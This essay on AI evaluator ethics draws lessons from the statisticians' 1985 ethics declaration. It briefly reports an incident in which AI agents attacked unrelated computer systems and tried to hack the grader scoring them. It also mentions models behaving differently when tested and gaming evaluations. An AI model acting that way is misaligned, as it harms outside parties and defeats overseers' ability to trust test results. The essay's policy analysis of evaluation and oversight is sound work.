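# The statisticians' ethics declaration of 1985 as a model for an enforceable code for AI evaluators and red-teamers

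## Who tests frontier AI systems, and for whom?

An AI evaluator designs, runs or reports tests of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do or what it is protected against. "Frontier" systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and only a few companies build them, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These developers rely on test results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments rely on the results to anticipate developments in AI. Most other people hear about them second-hand, as a claim that a model is safe. Evaluators share no enforceable code of conduct.

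Statisticians faced a similar problem decades earlier, since employers, funders and governments may want their findings to come out a certain way. In 1985 the International Statistical Institute (ISI), a worldwide association of statisticians, adopted a Declaration on Professional Ethics. When a statistician's obligations clash, the declaration ranks none above another and leaves the decision to the statistician. The ISI offered the text as "guidance rather than regulation". Anyone who wants to adapt it for AI evaluators therefore has to ask whether a code that relies on individual judgement can be enforced.

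### Evaluations and red-team exercises

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks or questions and scores the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes an example in which evaluators hide a "flag" inside a target computer system and set an AI agent to find it. Software can score the attempt because the agent either captures the flag or does not. A series of these challenges measures the model's hacking skill.

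Other evaluations measure how a model tends to behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. The request is innocent, but a bad answer could hurt someone. The test measures whether the model did the right thing. According to the same paper, when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a particular set of tests. The people who chose the questions and wrote the scoring rules therefore helped shape that claim.

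A red-teamer attacks an AI system to find its failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes adversarial testing as a structured attempt to get round a model's safeguards with the techniques a malicious person might use. At the AI Security Institute, a domain expert may start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get towards it, or may work through the steps of a particular crime to see which ones the model will help with. Red-teaming takes a lot of human effort, so it covers less than automated tests do, according to the institute, whose staff usually try each scenario only once. A result that shows no failures may therefore reflect the red-teamer's skill and the hours available as much as the model itself.

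### Four positions from which people test

Some evaluators work for the developer. Anthropic's own staff build and run the tests that inform its release decisions. Lama Ahmad, who leads "frontier assurances" at OpenAI, publicly defended the access that the company gives outside assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees know the system best and can see most of it, but their employer wants to release it. OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outsiders.

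Contractors sell developers specialised test design, or extra capacity when the developer's own team is overloaded. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "supplementation". The nearest named example from late 2026 is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models and one of four organisations that OpenAI brought in that November. OpenAI says that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work and will use the findings to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That judgement is based on how the job is set up and doesn't establish whether OpenAI pays a fee.

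Transluce, another of the four, is an independent non-profit. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, devices and workspace.

The AI Security Institute is the usual example of a government institute that tests frontier AI systems. It has been building its testing team since November 2023 and has national security knowledge that private evaluators lack. It works with AI companies to test some of their models before release.

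Transluce and the institute are third-party evaluators because they work for neither the developer nor its owners. A contractor hired by the developer is a borderline case. Such a contractor may be honest, but a reader who sees "external testing" in a company's report cannot tell whether the tester had an incentive to please the company.

### The commitments of September 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models through an external interface shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, points out that a company may use a model internally long before the public sees it, and that a misaligned model could do damage there. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its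 monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

An accident in the summer of 2026 strengthened these arguments. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons to slow down. The other is that AI progress had sped up sharply since roughly that summer, as AI took on more of the work of building the next AI. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a swarm that is just as misaligned and more capable.

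The first step in Amodei's plan is to place third-party evaluators inside the developer, with continuing access. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to the step without waiting for rivals. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft made similar calls within days.

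OpenAI gave outside assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR (a non-profit that Amodei had mentioned as a model evaluator) and Transluce. Apollo sent six people for four months. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to answer its main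 question, whether the models can act against users and whether safeguards would detect it.

The pilot deserves some credit. OpenAI ran it voluntarily, and evaluators can see training records and unreleased models that outsiders rarely saw before. But it moved evaluators into the developer's building before anyone had agreed what they owe to the developer and to everyone else.

### Who has a claim on the evaluator

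The developer wants speed and secrecy. The AI Security Institute calls rigorous testing on tight timelines, especially before release, a key challenge. It estimated early on that automated tests take a few days and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks, so the time available determines which tests are run. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". The companies have reason to worry, since a person who works inside one laboratory could carry its methods to a rival. But one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a developer guards most closely can be the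 same information a reader needs to judge the risk.

Funders, whether foundations, governments or the developers themselves, usually want something to show for their money. A clear verdict is the easiest thing to show, but evaluators can seldom honestly give one. The AI Security Institute, in that early account, considered the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that a good score may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. A funder's reputation also affects the evaluator's. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some third-party evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a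 long interest in AI risk.

Governments want early warning of dangerous AI skills, and repeated tests let officials track those skills as they develop and prepare for them. Some lawmakers also want evaluators to pass judgment on AI systems. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries are among those seeking mandatory AI audits.

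The public has an interest in openness because people outside the companies have no other way to check what a company says about itself. NPR credits outside evaluators with raising awareness of the risks and points to a November report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. Other evaluators need openness about methods, because they can't repeat a colleague's test without knowing how it was run. The Frontier Model Forum admits that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Evaluators also benefit from each other's discretion, since one evaluator's leak could make developers warier of the rest.

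Outsiders are people and organisations that are not party to a test but can be harmed by it or its published results, and they want safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a task in which it had no part. Publication can also do harm. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documents about a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. In such cases the public's claim to openness conflicts with the outsiders' claim to safety, and even an evaluator with no commercial ties would have to choose how much to publish.

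### Two kinds of conflict

People often confuse conflicts of interest with conflicts of obligations. A conflict of interest arises when a personal or institutional gain could bias professional judgement, while a conflict of obligations arises when someone has two legitimate duties and cannot fully meet both. Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, helps much less with a conflict of obligations.

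Transluce's pilot can illustrate both. The non-profit takes no fee, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, and OpenAI will have a say in whether that happens. This gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which is a mild and ordinary conflict of interest. Transluce has published the plan. Disclosure does not remove any bias, but it lets readers allow for it, for example by discounting the eventual report if it seems suspiciously gentle. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) accordingly includes disclosure of such conflicts among its conditions.

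Suppose the team finds signs of serious deception in a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI gave Transluce's staff access because they promised to keep to those terms, and if evaluators broke such promises, developers would have good reason to stop admitting them. Yet the staff may also owe a warning to people whom the model could harm. Publicly disclosing both duties would not tell Transluce which to follow, because the conflict does not come from a bribe or a bias.

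Careful contract terms can reduce the problem. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so in the imagined case somebody with authority would hear of the danger. It may also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce secured these safeguards before the work began, which is the best time to do it. But if the committee hears the warning and does nothing, the contract offers no further help, and the evaluator needs some other guide.

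### What AI evaluation lacks as a profession

In many occupations that guide is a professional code, a written statement of what practitioners owe to clients, employers, the public and one another, normally adopted by their own association. Some codes are only advisory, but others contain rules, and a practitioner who breaks them can lose the right to practise. An enforceable code depends on much more than its text. Doctors, for instance, must qualify before they can practise, they belong to recognised bodies, they share methods against which a colleague can judge their work, and a tribunal can strike them off.

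Nobody has to pass an examination to become an AI evaluator. The existing check is done by the developer. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has every right to vet the people it lets into its offices, but vetting by the company under test is a poor substitute for a qualification because it cannot show the public that the evaluator is competent or independent.

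Membership bodies are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for the conditions of outside testing, and the United Kingdom plans a professional register, a public list of practitioners who accept a code and can be removed for breaking it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's September essay. Such a body might well produce useful technical standards, but evaluators would then work under rules written by the companies they test.

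The gap in methods is probably the hardest to close. To find an evaluator negligent, a disciplinary panel must be able to say what a competent evaluator would have done, and in much of this field competent people still disagree. Inventing a result or hiding a payment is misconduct under any method, so the only obstacle to disciplining it is that no panel exists. The penalty an evaluator can most readily foresee is loss of access, which the developer imposes. That may deter an evaluator from leaking a trade secret, but it does not deter one from writing a report that is too favorable to the developer.

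## What did the statisticians' declaration of 1985 say, and why did it leave decisions to the statistician?

According to *Professional Ethics for Statisticians* (Hogan and Steffey, 2014), the American Statistical Association, founded in 1839, had no written code of conduct for more than a century. A committee first recommended one in 1949, but the association put off further action in 1956 after a survey found limited interest among its members. It approved a code in 1981, but only for a three-year trial.

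The International Statistical Institute (ISI) set up a committee on professional ethics in 1969. The committee's work led to a draft that W. Edwards Deming, an American consultant on statistical surveys, published in 1972 as a "personal view". According to the bibliography in the *ISI Declaration on Professional Ethics 1985* (1985), the draft dealt mostly with relations between a consulting statistician and the client. Deming's *Principles of Professional Statistical Practice* (1965) had already set out how to divide responsibilities between the statistician and the other experts on a study. That approach suits a consultant, who can write the division into a contract, but it offers less to people who never sign one, such as the households that answer a survey or the public that reads the results.

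In 1979 the ISI started again with a broader committee. Roger Jowell, a British survey researcher, chaired it, and Deming was among the four other original members. A plenary meeting in Buenos Aires in 1981 supported a code. The committee then consulted the whole membership, in writing and at open meetings, and members were still debating the draft in the week before the vote. The ISI's General Assembly adopted it on 21 August 1985 as a "declaration" rather than the "code" originally planned.

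### The argument of the preamble

The committee sets no rigid rules because it concludes that "no declaration could successfully impose" them on statisticians everywhere. It reasons that statisticians work under different laws, political systems and cultures, and that each branch of the discipline has its own techniques and approach to ethics. A statistician in medicine, for example, works beside doctors, who have their own conventions. Even two statisticians in the same branch and setting may hold different moral views.

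Even a statistician who accepted every principle in the declaration would sometimes have to choose between them, knowingly or not, because following one can get in the way of following another. The committee leaves these choices to the statistician. It does not rank the principles, and it warns readers not to treat the order of the clauses as an order of importance. Statisticians may depart from the principles, but any departure should be "the result of deliberation rather than of ignorance".

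The committee concludes too much from the existence of disagreement. People who disagree about a great deal can still agree that nobody should invent data. Desmond and Dierickx compared the research integrity codes of European countries in *Bioethics* and found that they differ on almost everything except what counts as egregious misconduct. Those codes cover research in general and are more recent than the Declaration, but the pattern suggests that a profession could adopt a few firm rules and leave the rest open.

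The argument from conflicting principles is stronger, because a fixed ranking leaves out how much is at stake on each side. If a code always put society's need for information above a subject's privacy, a statistician would have to publish a slightly more detailed table even if the extra detail exposed one family's illness. Under the opposite ranking, a trivial loss of privacy would block a very useful table. Somebody has to judge each case, and the statistician usually knows it best.

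The committee also left out general norms, "such as compliance with the law or the need for probity", and kept as far as possible to matters specific to statistical work. The Declaration therefore contains little about theft, bribery or forgery.

### Obligations to society

The clauses fall into four groups, based on whom the statistician has obligations to. The first group covers obligations to society and starts from the belief that people benefit from wider access to well-grounded information. Under clause 1.2, statisticians should extend the scope of their work and communicate their findings for the benefit of as many people as possible.

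The commentary on this clause mostly explains why statisticians often can't follow it. Academics depend on funders and journal editors. Statisticians in government and business have even less freedom. Their employers may impose secrecy, press them to delay or withhold findings, or drop a series of figures for reasons that have little to do with technique. The employer may also make the final decision.

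The committee advises settling who controls what before the results exist, because the greatest problems seem to arise when such questions "remain unresolved until the data emerge". A government office can announce publication dates in advance, which obliges it to release the figures then, even if they embarrass a minister. A consultant can specify in the contract that they keep control of some of the findings or the details of the methods. Transluce likewise agreed its reporting rights with OpenAI before starting work.

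Publication can also hurt people. The commentary on clause 1.1 gives the example of a survey that finds a very high crime rate in one district, which may give everyone who lives there a bad name. If the police respond by moving officers in from safer districts, society as a whole may gain while the safer districts lose protection. The committee asks statisticians to consider such consequences and to guard against predictable misuse. It does not ask them to stop people from acting on the findings, since that would defeat the purpose of collecting them.

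Clause 1.3 reads more like a rule. Statisticians should uphold their integrity "without fear or favour". They should not help to select methods designed to mislead, or misrepresent findings by what they report or leave out. A chart whose starting year exaggerates a trend could breach this clause even if every number in it were correct. The commentary acknowledges that science is never entirely objective, because a statistician's values, employer and source of funding affect which questions get attention. Statisticians still have to pursue objectivity and be open about any obstacles to it.

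### Obligations to funders and employers

Clause 2.1 extends the advice about timing to the whole working relationship. The statistician should clarify in advance what each side owes the other, for example by showing the employer the relevant parts of a professional code. The committee doubts that consultants are in practice much better placed than employees to insist on this. Consultants negotiate a contract for each project, while employees have generally agreed to follow instructions, but consultants also need the money and have little security. Employees usually have safer posts, and often have statistical colleagues with whom they can establish conventions that an employer learns to respect.

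Under clause 2.3, statisticians should refuse contract terms that depend on a particular outcome, such as a fee for favourable findings. The commentary describes a less obvious example, in which a client wants a guaranteed minimum response rate for a voluntary survey. A statistician who agrees is promising that people will take part before anyone has asked them. If too few do, the statistician may have to keep the promise by pressuring the others, which would undermine their free consent. The contract would then have created a conflict between the statistician's duty to the client and the duty to the subjects.

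Under clause 2.4, a funder may legitimately require a statistician to keep the funder's information confidential, but the methods used to produce published data should be open. Because the clause refers only to published data, an employer who suppresses the findings altogether can keep the methods secret as well. The commentary goes further and says that methods should, as far as practicable, be free from confidentiality restrictions so that other statisticians can assess them and benefit from them.

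The committee treats the relationship as mutual. Employers can expect statisticians to be competent, discreet and candid about the limits of the data, and to mention a cheaper method if there is one. Statisticians can expect employers to respect the integrity of the data and leave technical decisions to them. The weakness of this arrangement is that only statisticians had adopted the Declaration, so an employer who ignored it broke no promise.

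### Obligations to colleagues

Statisticians get access to data partly because people trust their profession. A survey team that deceives or pesters people makes it harder for the next team to get interviews. The committee therefore asks statisticians to leave a field in a state that lets others work there later. It also admits that the reputation of statistics depends less on what professional bodies say about ethics than on how individual statisticians behave.

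Under clause 3.1, statisticians should promote public confidence in statistics without exaggerating how accurate their data are or how much they explain. These aims can conflict in the short run, since an honest account of a survey's errors may make it look weak. Statisticians can mislead by understating or overstating the reliability of their data, and the committee offers no general guideline beyond "a counsel of caution". It warns more firmly that attempts to cover up errors can damage the reputation of statistics in general as well as that of the people responsible.

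Clause 3.2 deals with scrutiny by other statisticians. Within the limits of confidentiality, a statistician should give colleagues enough information to assess the methods and findings, and those colleagues should criticise the methods, not the person who chose them. Competition can also limit this scrutiny, because a statistician with a better technique may want to keep it from rivals. The committee asks the statistician to weigh any advantage from secrecy against the harm to statistical knowledge, but does not say how much harm would be too much.

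### Obligations to subjects

The longest group of clauses concerns subjects, the people, households and corporate entities that statisticians study. Under clause 4.2, inquiries that involve people's active participation should be based, as far as practicable, on their freely given informed consent. People in a voluntary survey should know that they can refuse at any stage and withdraw the data they have just supplied. The statistician should not deliberately withhold information likely to affect their willingness to take part. Official statisticians, who often run compulsory surveys, had reservations about informed consent during the drafting. For compulsory surveys, the clause requires only that participation be as informed as possible.

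The committee calls the principle of informed consent "necessarily vague". It lists twelve items that subjects might want to know, among them the funder's identity, the possible harm and the arrangements for storing the data, and leaves the statistician to choose among them. It also admits that full information can ruin a measurement, because people who know a study's purpose, or even that they are being observed, may behave differently. The committee considers deliberate deception rare in statistics and "extremely difficult to defend", but thinks a ban would be unrealistic. It says statisticians who observe people covertly should treat any sign of reluctance as a refusal and, where practicable, ask for consent once the study no longer depends on secrecy.

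Under clause 4.4, the statistician should protect subjects from harm as far as possible, even if they volunteered or the law required them to take part. The committee's commentary discusses whether a statistician should oppose a medical experiment with serious risks when the volunteers know about the risks and the statistician is convinced that the experiment is important. The committee answers that "probably the best advice is to seek advice", above all from people who are not parties to the experiment. This is sensible because outsiders have less reason to play down the danger, but the Declaration gives them no more guidance than it gave the statistician.

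### Jowell's case for an educational code

A profession's code can be regulatory, aspirational or educational. A regulatory code sets rules, and someone can judge and punish a breach. An aspirational code states ideals to strive for. An educational code informs practitioners' own decisions. According to the Declaration's bibliography, Jowell argued in a 1983 paper for the educational kind over the other two.

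The preamble by Jowell's committee contains the main argument against regulation. If statisticians around the world hold different moral views, a tribunal that enforced one set of rules would impose some members' views on the others. The tribunal would also have to decide which duty took priority when two conflicted, because the committee had declined to rank them.

Aspirational codes have a different weakness, which is that they can be too general to help when principles conflict. An oath for statisticians that William Freeman proposed in 1952, quoted by Hogan and Steffey, includes the line "I will be a seeker of truth". Few people would object to that line, but it does not help a statistician who has found an important truth in data that a client supplied in confidence. Jowell's committee wrote for a person in that position, so its commentaries discuss conflicts between principles at length.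 The reading lists serve the same purpose and include authors who disagree. On informed consent, for example, the committee refers readers to one author who considers a consent requirement inappropriate for ethnographic research and to another who defends it.

People do not always use these labels in the same way. The *RESPECT code*, a European code for socio-economic research, calls itself aspirational, but it is intended to aid informed decisions, not replace them, which fits the definition of an educational code. It also holds employers, professional associations and funders responsible for supporting researchers facing difficult decisions. This support matters because an educational code puts a heavy burden on one person, who may be junior and may need the job.

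Jowell's reasons for wanting a code also favour education over punishment. Hogan and Steffey list the reasons he gave in his paper at the Buenos Aires meeting, and catching or punishing bad statisticians is not among them. A code could defend statisticians against improper pressure from clients and employers, answer people who saw statistics as "a mischievous and meddlesome discipline", and strengthen statisticians' professional identity.

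The Declaration was also easy to adopt because it carried no penalties. Statistics Finland, the national statistical office, based its first Code of Professional Conduct on it in 1993. Other offices could likewise adapt its principles to their own laws without accepting the authority of an international tribunal.

### How much does the Declaration forbid?

A code that lets people depart from any rule after careful thought may forbid very little. A statistician might, for example, accept a bonus for favourable findings, contrary to clause 2.3, after spending a week thinking carefully about a small firm's survival and its staff's jobs. That would satisfy the preamble's call for deliberation. The Declaration doesn't require statisticians to record their reasons or explain them to anyone, so a colleague who looked into the case later would struggle to tell real deliberation from an excuse.

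This reading is somewhat uncharitable. The committee mentions departures just after it discusses conflicts between principles, so it probably had in mind someone who gives up one obligation to meet another, and the firm's survival is not among the Declaration's obligations. Some clauses also lack the usual qualifications. Clause 2.3 omits the phrase "as far as practicable", and clause 4.5 says statisticians should keep subjects' records confidential whether or not anyone has promised it. Still, the preamble does not limit departures to real conflicts between principles, and the ISI appointed nobody to decide whether a conflict was real.

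The objection also applies to Jowell's hope that a code would protect statisticians from pressure. A statistician can resist an employer more easily by saying that the profession prohibits something than by saying that it advises against it. An employer who has read the preamble can reply that the Declaration allows exceptions and that this should be one. The Declaration is most useful before a project starts, when the statistician can still get a clause written into the contract. Once unwelcome results have come in, the statistician can draw good arguments from it but cannot make the employer accept them.

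### The revisions of 2010 and 2023

In 2006 the Executive Committee of the International Statistical Institute (ISI) asked its ethics committee to consider updating the declaration. Members discussed a revised text in Lisbon the following year, and the ISI Council adopted a new version in July 2010. Jowell served on the committee that prepared it. A second update, the ISI's *Declaration on Professional Ethics* (July 2023), followed because statisticians were drawing on more varied sources of data, linking data sets and using methods that needed much more computation.

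The current preamble still accepts that obligations compete, sets no priorities among them and urges deliberation before any departure from the principles. But the ISI has dropped one of its arguments for this approach by removing the mention of differing moral precepts and the claim that no declaration could impose rigid rules on statisticians everywhere.

The current preamble also requires statisticians to make sure that their actions "do not favour any group at the expense of any other" and do not conflict with any of the principles. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preamble, which says that they cannot always meet all their obligations. A statistician who has to choose between keeping a client's secret and telling the public what it needs to know will sometimes favour one group at the expense of another, however carefully they deliberate.

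The 2010 revision added a statement of shared values (respect, professionalism, truthfulness and integrity) and combined and reordered the clauses. The current text has twelve principles. The old commentaries are now separate from the principles, in the International Statistical Institute's *Background Documentation and Bibliography*. This makes the Declaration much shorter but less educational, since someone who reads only the current text gets the principles without the accounts of how they conflict.

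Several obligations changed in substance between 1985 and 2023.

| Matter | 1985 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying roles with an employer or client | In advance | No time stated |
| Methods that must stay open despite confidentiality | Those behind published data | Those behind published data or used to conduct the inquiry |
| Who should receive information about methods | Colleagues, within the limits of confidentiality | The public |
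| Personal or financial stake in the outcome | No specific clause | Avoid the assignment |
| Misuse of findings | Guard against it where predictable | Also inform potential users when it occurs |
| Informed consent | A separate clause, with rights to refuse and withdraw | One sentence, "insofar as possible" |
| General misconduct | Mostly left to general norms | No deception, and no attempt to prevent reports of misconduct |

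Most of these changes make the text firmer. The new wording on confidential methods closes the gap in clause 2.4, since an employer can no longer cite the principle to hide the methods of an unpublished inquiry. The rule on personal and financial stakes addresses a subject the original left out. Clause 1.1 of the original, "Considering Conflicting Interests", covers conflicts between society's interest in information and other people's interests, not a statistician's own gain.

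The change to the rule on roles, by contrast, weakened it. The earlier wording, still on the International Statistical Institute's background page, requires both sides to understand their obligations "in advance". The 2023 text omits that phrase, although early agreement was the most practical advice in the original.

The preamble to the 2023 text also includes artificial intelligence among the fields in which statisticians work and the tools they help to develop. It counts a wide range of people who create or use statistical data and tools as statisticians, with or without a degree in the subject, and many AI evaluators would qualify under this definition. In one footnote, the International Statistical Institute acknowledges that machine learning and AI raise new ethical issues. In another, it gives AI as an example of a field that may need its own additions to the ethical framework, which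 statisticians should develop with experts from other disciplines. The twelve principles contain no such additions and do not mention AI.

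## Have statisticians' codes protected statisticians or punished misconduct?

The Declaration appointed nobody to judge whether a statistician had kept to it, and in the four decades since, statisticians' societies mostly haven't either. They have instead used their codes to defend honest statisticians against governments, which has helped some people, usually slowly. They have left the punishment of misconduct to employers, journals and courts.

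### What the societies do about a breach

The ISI set up an ethics committee when it adopted the Declaration, but the committee did little until about 2000. It revived after a conference in Buenos Aires in June 1998 that rallied foreign support for Argentina's statistics office, whose employment surveys the country's president had attacked. In 2010 an Advisory Board on Ethics took over. The board advises the ISI's leadership and has dealt mostly with official statistics, including cases in which governments prosecuted or penalised statisticians for doing their jobs properly.

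According to Tractenberg and Park (2023), in *How does international guidance for statistical practice align with the ASA*, the ISI tells statisticians that it supports them, raises concerns with national authorities and international agencies, and issues joint statements with other societies. These methods are all aimed at people who put pressure on statisticians, and none would affect a member who invents data.

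The American Statistical Association created a committee in 1977 to work on a "code of conduct", a firmer aim than the "ethical guidelines" its 1981 successor worked on. *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (Hurwitz and Gardenier, 2012) dates the interim version to 1980, the trial version to 1983 and the formal one to 1989. The association's journal, *The American Statistician*, published the committee's report, *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (Ireland, Hayek and colleagues, 1983), as part of a debate among 15 authors. Jowell's case for an educational code appeared the same year.

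The American Statistical Association ended up close to Jowell's position. According to Hogan and Steffey, its ethics committee had no authority in 2014 to act on, rule on or arbitrate ethical matters. Its *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (1999) also conceded that the guidelines "may be partially conflicting in specific cases", much as the ISI had done. They told statisticians to follow the procedure in a misconduct investigation, keep it confidential while it lasted, disclose the result honestly, and help the accused and the witnesses get back to work afterwards. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that somebody else is running the investigation.

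The current guidelines date from 2022, and the association expects to revise them in 2027. They contain 60 items under eight principles, one of them on potential misconduct. Like the ISI's 2023 text, they cover anyone who does statistical work, whatever their job title. The association has real leverage only over people who seek its accreditation. Hurwitz and Gardenier report that these applicants must agree to abide by the guidelines. Accreditation is voluntary, though, and a statistician who lost it could keep working.

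Britain's Royal Statistical Society goes further than the other two societies. Its code binds its fellows, and a complaint can lead to a disciplinary procedure and, in a serious case, expulsion. Yet none of the three is known for expelling anyone over bad statistics. This may be because members behave well, panels settle matters in private, or nobody complains. There are no comprehensive figures on breaches, so it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

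Pollsters do have a public case of enforcement. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Gilbert Burnham, who had led a survey of deaths in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, for refusing to disclose essential facts about the survey's methods. Burnham was not a member, so the association could not expel him and published its finding instead. It didn't need to decide whether the estimated death toll was right, which experts were still disputing. Its code requires researchers to disclose how they carried out a survey, and a refusal is fairly easy to establish. A profession can enforce such a rule even when its members disagree about the best method.

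### Clients who ask for the wrong thing

Published disciplinary cases are a poor guide to how often statisticians come under improper pressure. Min Qi Wang, Alice Yan and Ralph Katz surveyed American consulting biostatisticians, whom medical researchers hire to design studies and analyse data, and published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2018. They contacted 522 biostatisticians and got usable answers from 390, or about 75 per cent. Respondents rated how serious various improper requests were and said how often they had received each during the previous five years.

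Only about 3 per cent of respondents had been asked to falsify a result's statistical significance. Roughly a quarter to a third had received each of four other requests that many respondents thought very serious: to remove or alter data records so that the data fitted the hypothesis better, to interpret findings by what the researcher had expected, to keep quiet about missing data that might bias the result, and to ignore broken assumptions when accounting for them would turn a positive result negative. Younger biostatisticians reported these four requests most.

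These figures depend on memory and on each respondent's idea of what is improper. A doctor who asks to drop three odd readings may be cheating or may not know better, and a statistician who answers a questionnaire years later may not remember which. A quarter of those contacted gave no usable answer, and their experiences may have been different. Most importantly, the survey measured only how often clients made such requests. It did not cover how respondents dealt with them, so it can't show how often statisticians agreed or whether a code helped anyone refuse.

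Improper requests usually come from people whom a statisticians' code does not bind. Hogan and Steffey, for example, present a teaching case in which a chemist is about to send results to the US Environmental Protection Agency in support of a product, and wants a statistician to confirm by email that the analysis is fine. The statistician reanalyses the raw data and gets the opposite result. The chemist is unhappy and wants to submit anyway. One of the discussion questions is what the statistician would do if the chemist were the boss.

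The 1999 guidelines also had a section for employers and clients, who must not press a statistician for a particular result regardless of its validity. Under the same guidelines, statisticians should not condone retaliation against people who responsibly report possible misconduct. The current version has a 12-item appendix for organisations. A statistician can show these passages to a manager, and a manager who cares about the company's reputation may well listen, but the association cannot make other managers comply.

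### Greece: a conviction annulled after fifteen years

Statisticians find pressure from governments harder to resist than pressure from chemists. Andreas Georgiou, an economist who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, became head of the Greek statistics office, ELSTAT, in 2010, after its predecessor had lost credibility. He put the previous year's government deficit at 15.4 per cent of GDP, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). The European Union supported his figures and methods. Greek authorities opened a criminal investigation into him in September 2011.

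Georgiou was charged with inflating the Greek deficit and so pushing the country deeper into austerity. Greek judges cleared him of this three times, most recently in 2019 (Xafa, 2025, *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*). He also faced a case for "simple slander", which in Greek law consists of true statements that damage someone's reputation. He lost in two courts before the Supreme Court annulled the appeal decision in May 2023.

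Georgiou was eventually convicted on a procedural charge, that he violated his duty by publishing the revised figures in November 2010 without putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. According to Amstat News (2023), the American Statistical Association's magazine, investigating judges and prosecutors repeatedly proposed dropping this charge, but their superiors refused each time. A court acquitted him in December 2016. Another court retried him in 2017, convicted him and imposed a suspended two-year prison sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld in June 2018.

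Georgiou could answer this point directly from the European Statistics Code of Practice, which European statistical authorities adopted in 2005. Under its indicator 1.4, the head of a statistics office has "sole responsibility" for such decisions. As Xafa argues in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues*, official figures are therefore not subject to a vote. The International Statistical Institute's *ISI Statement on the Reopening of the Case Against Andreas Georgiou* (2025) cited the same indicator, as did the American Statistical Association that month. Six statistical societies had already commended Georgiou in 2018.

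The Declaration on its own would have been a weaker defence. It states that statisticians should uphold their integrity without fear or favour, and a prosecutor could accept that and still ask why the board never voted. The European rule settled who had the right to decide, so statisticians abroad could defend Georgiou without checking the Greek accounts themselves.

A foreign society's commendation has no legal force in Athens, and it did not stop the Greek courts from convicting Georgiou. Tractenberg and Park describe the European Code of Practice as a self-regulatory instrument. But in March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial, because the Greek Supreme Court had given no reasons for refusing to ask the European Union's Court of Justice how to interpret the code. Georgiou could raise that question because the EU's regulation on statistics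 refers to the code, which made a document written by statisticians a matter of European law. In 2015 the EU also wrote the sole responsibility of chief statisticians into the regulation itself.

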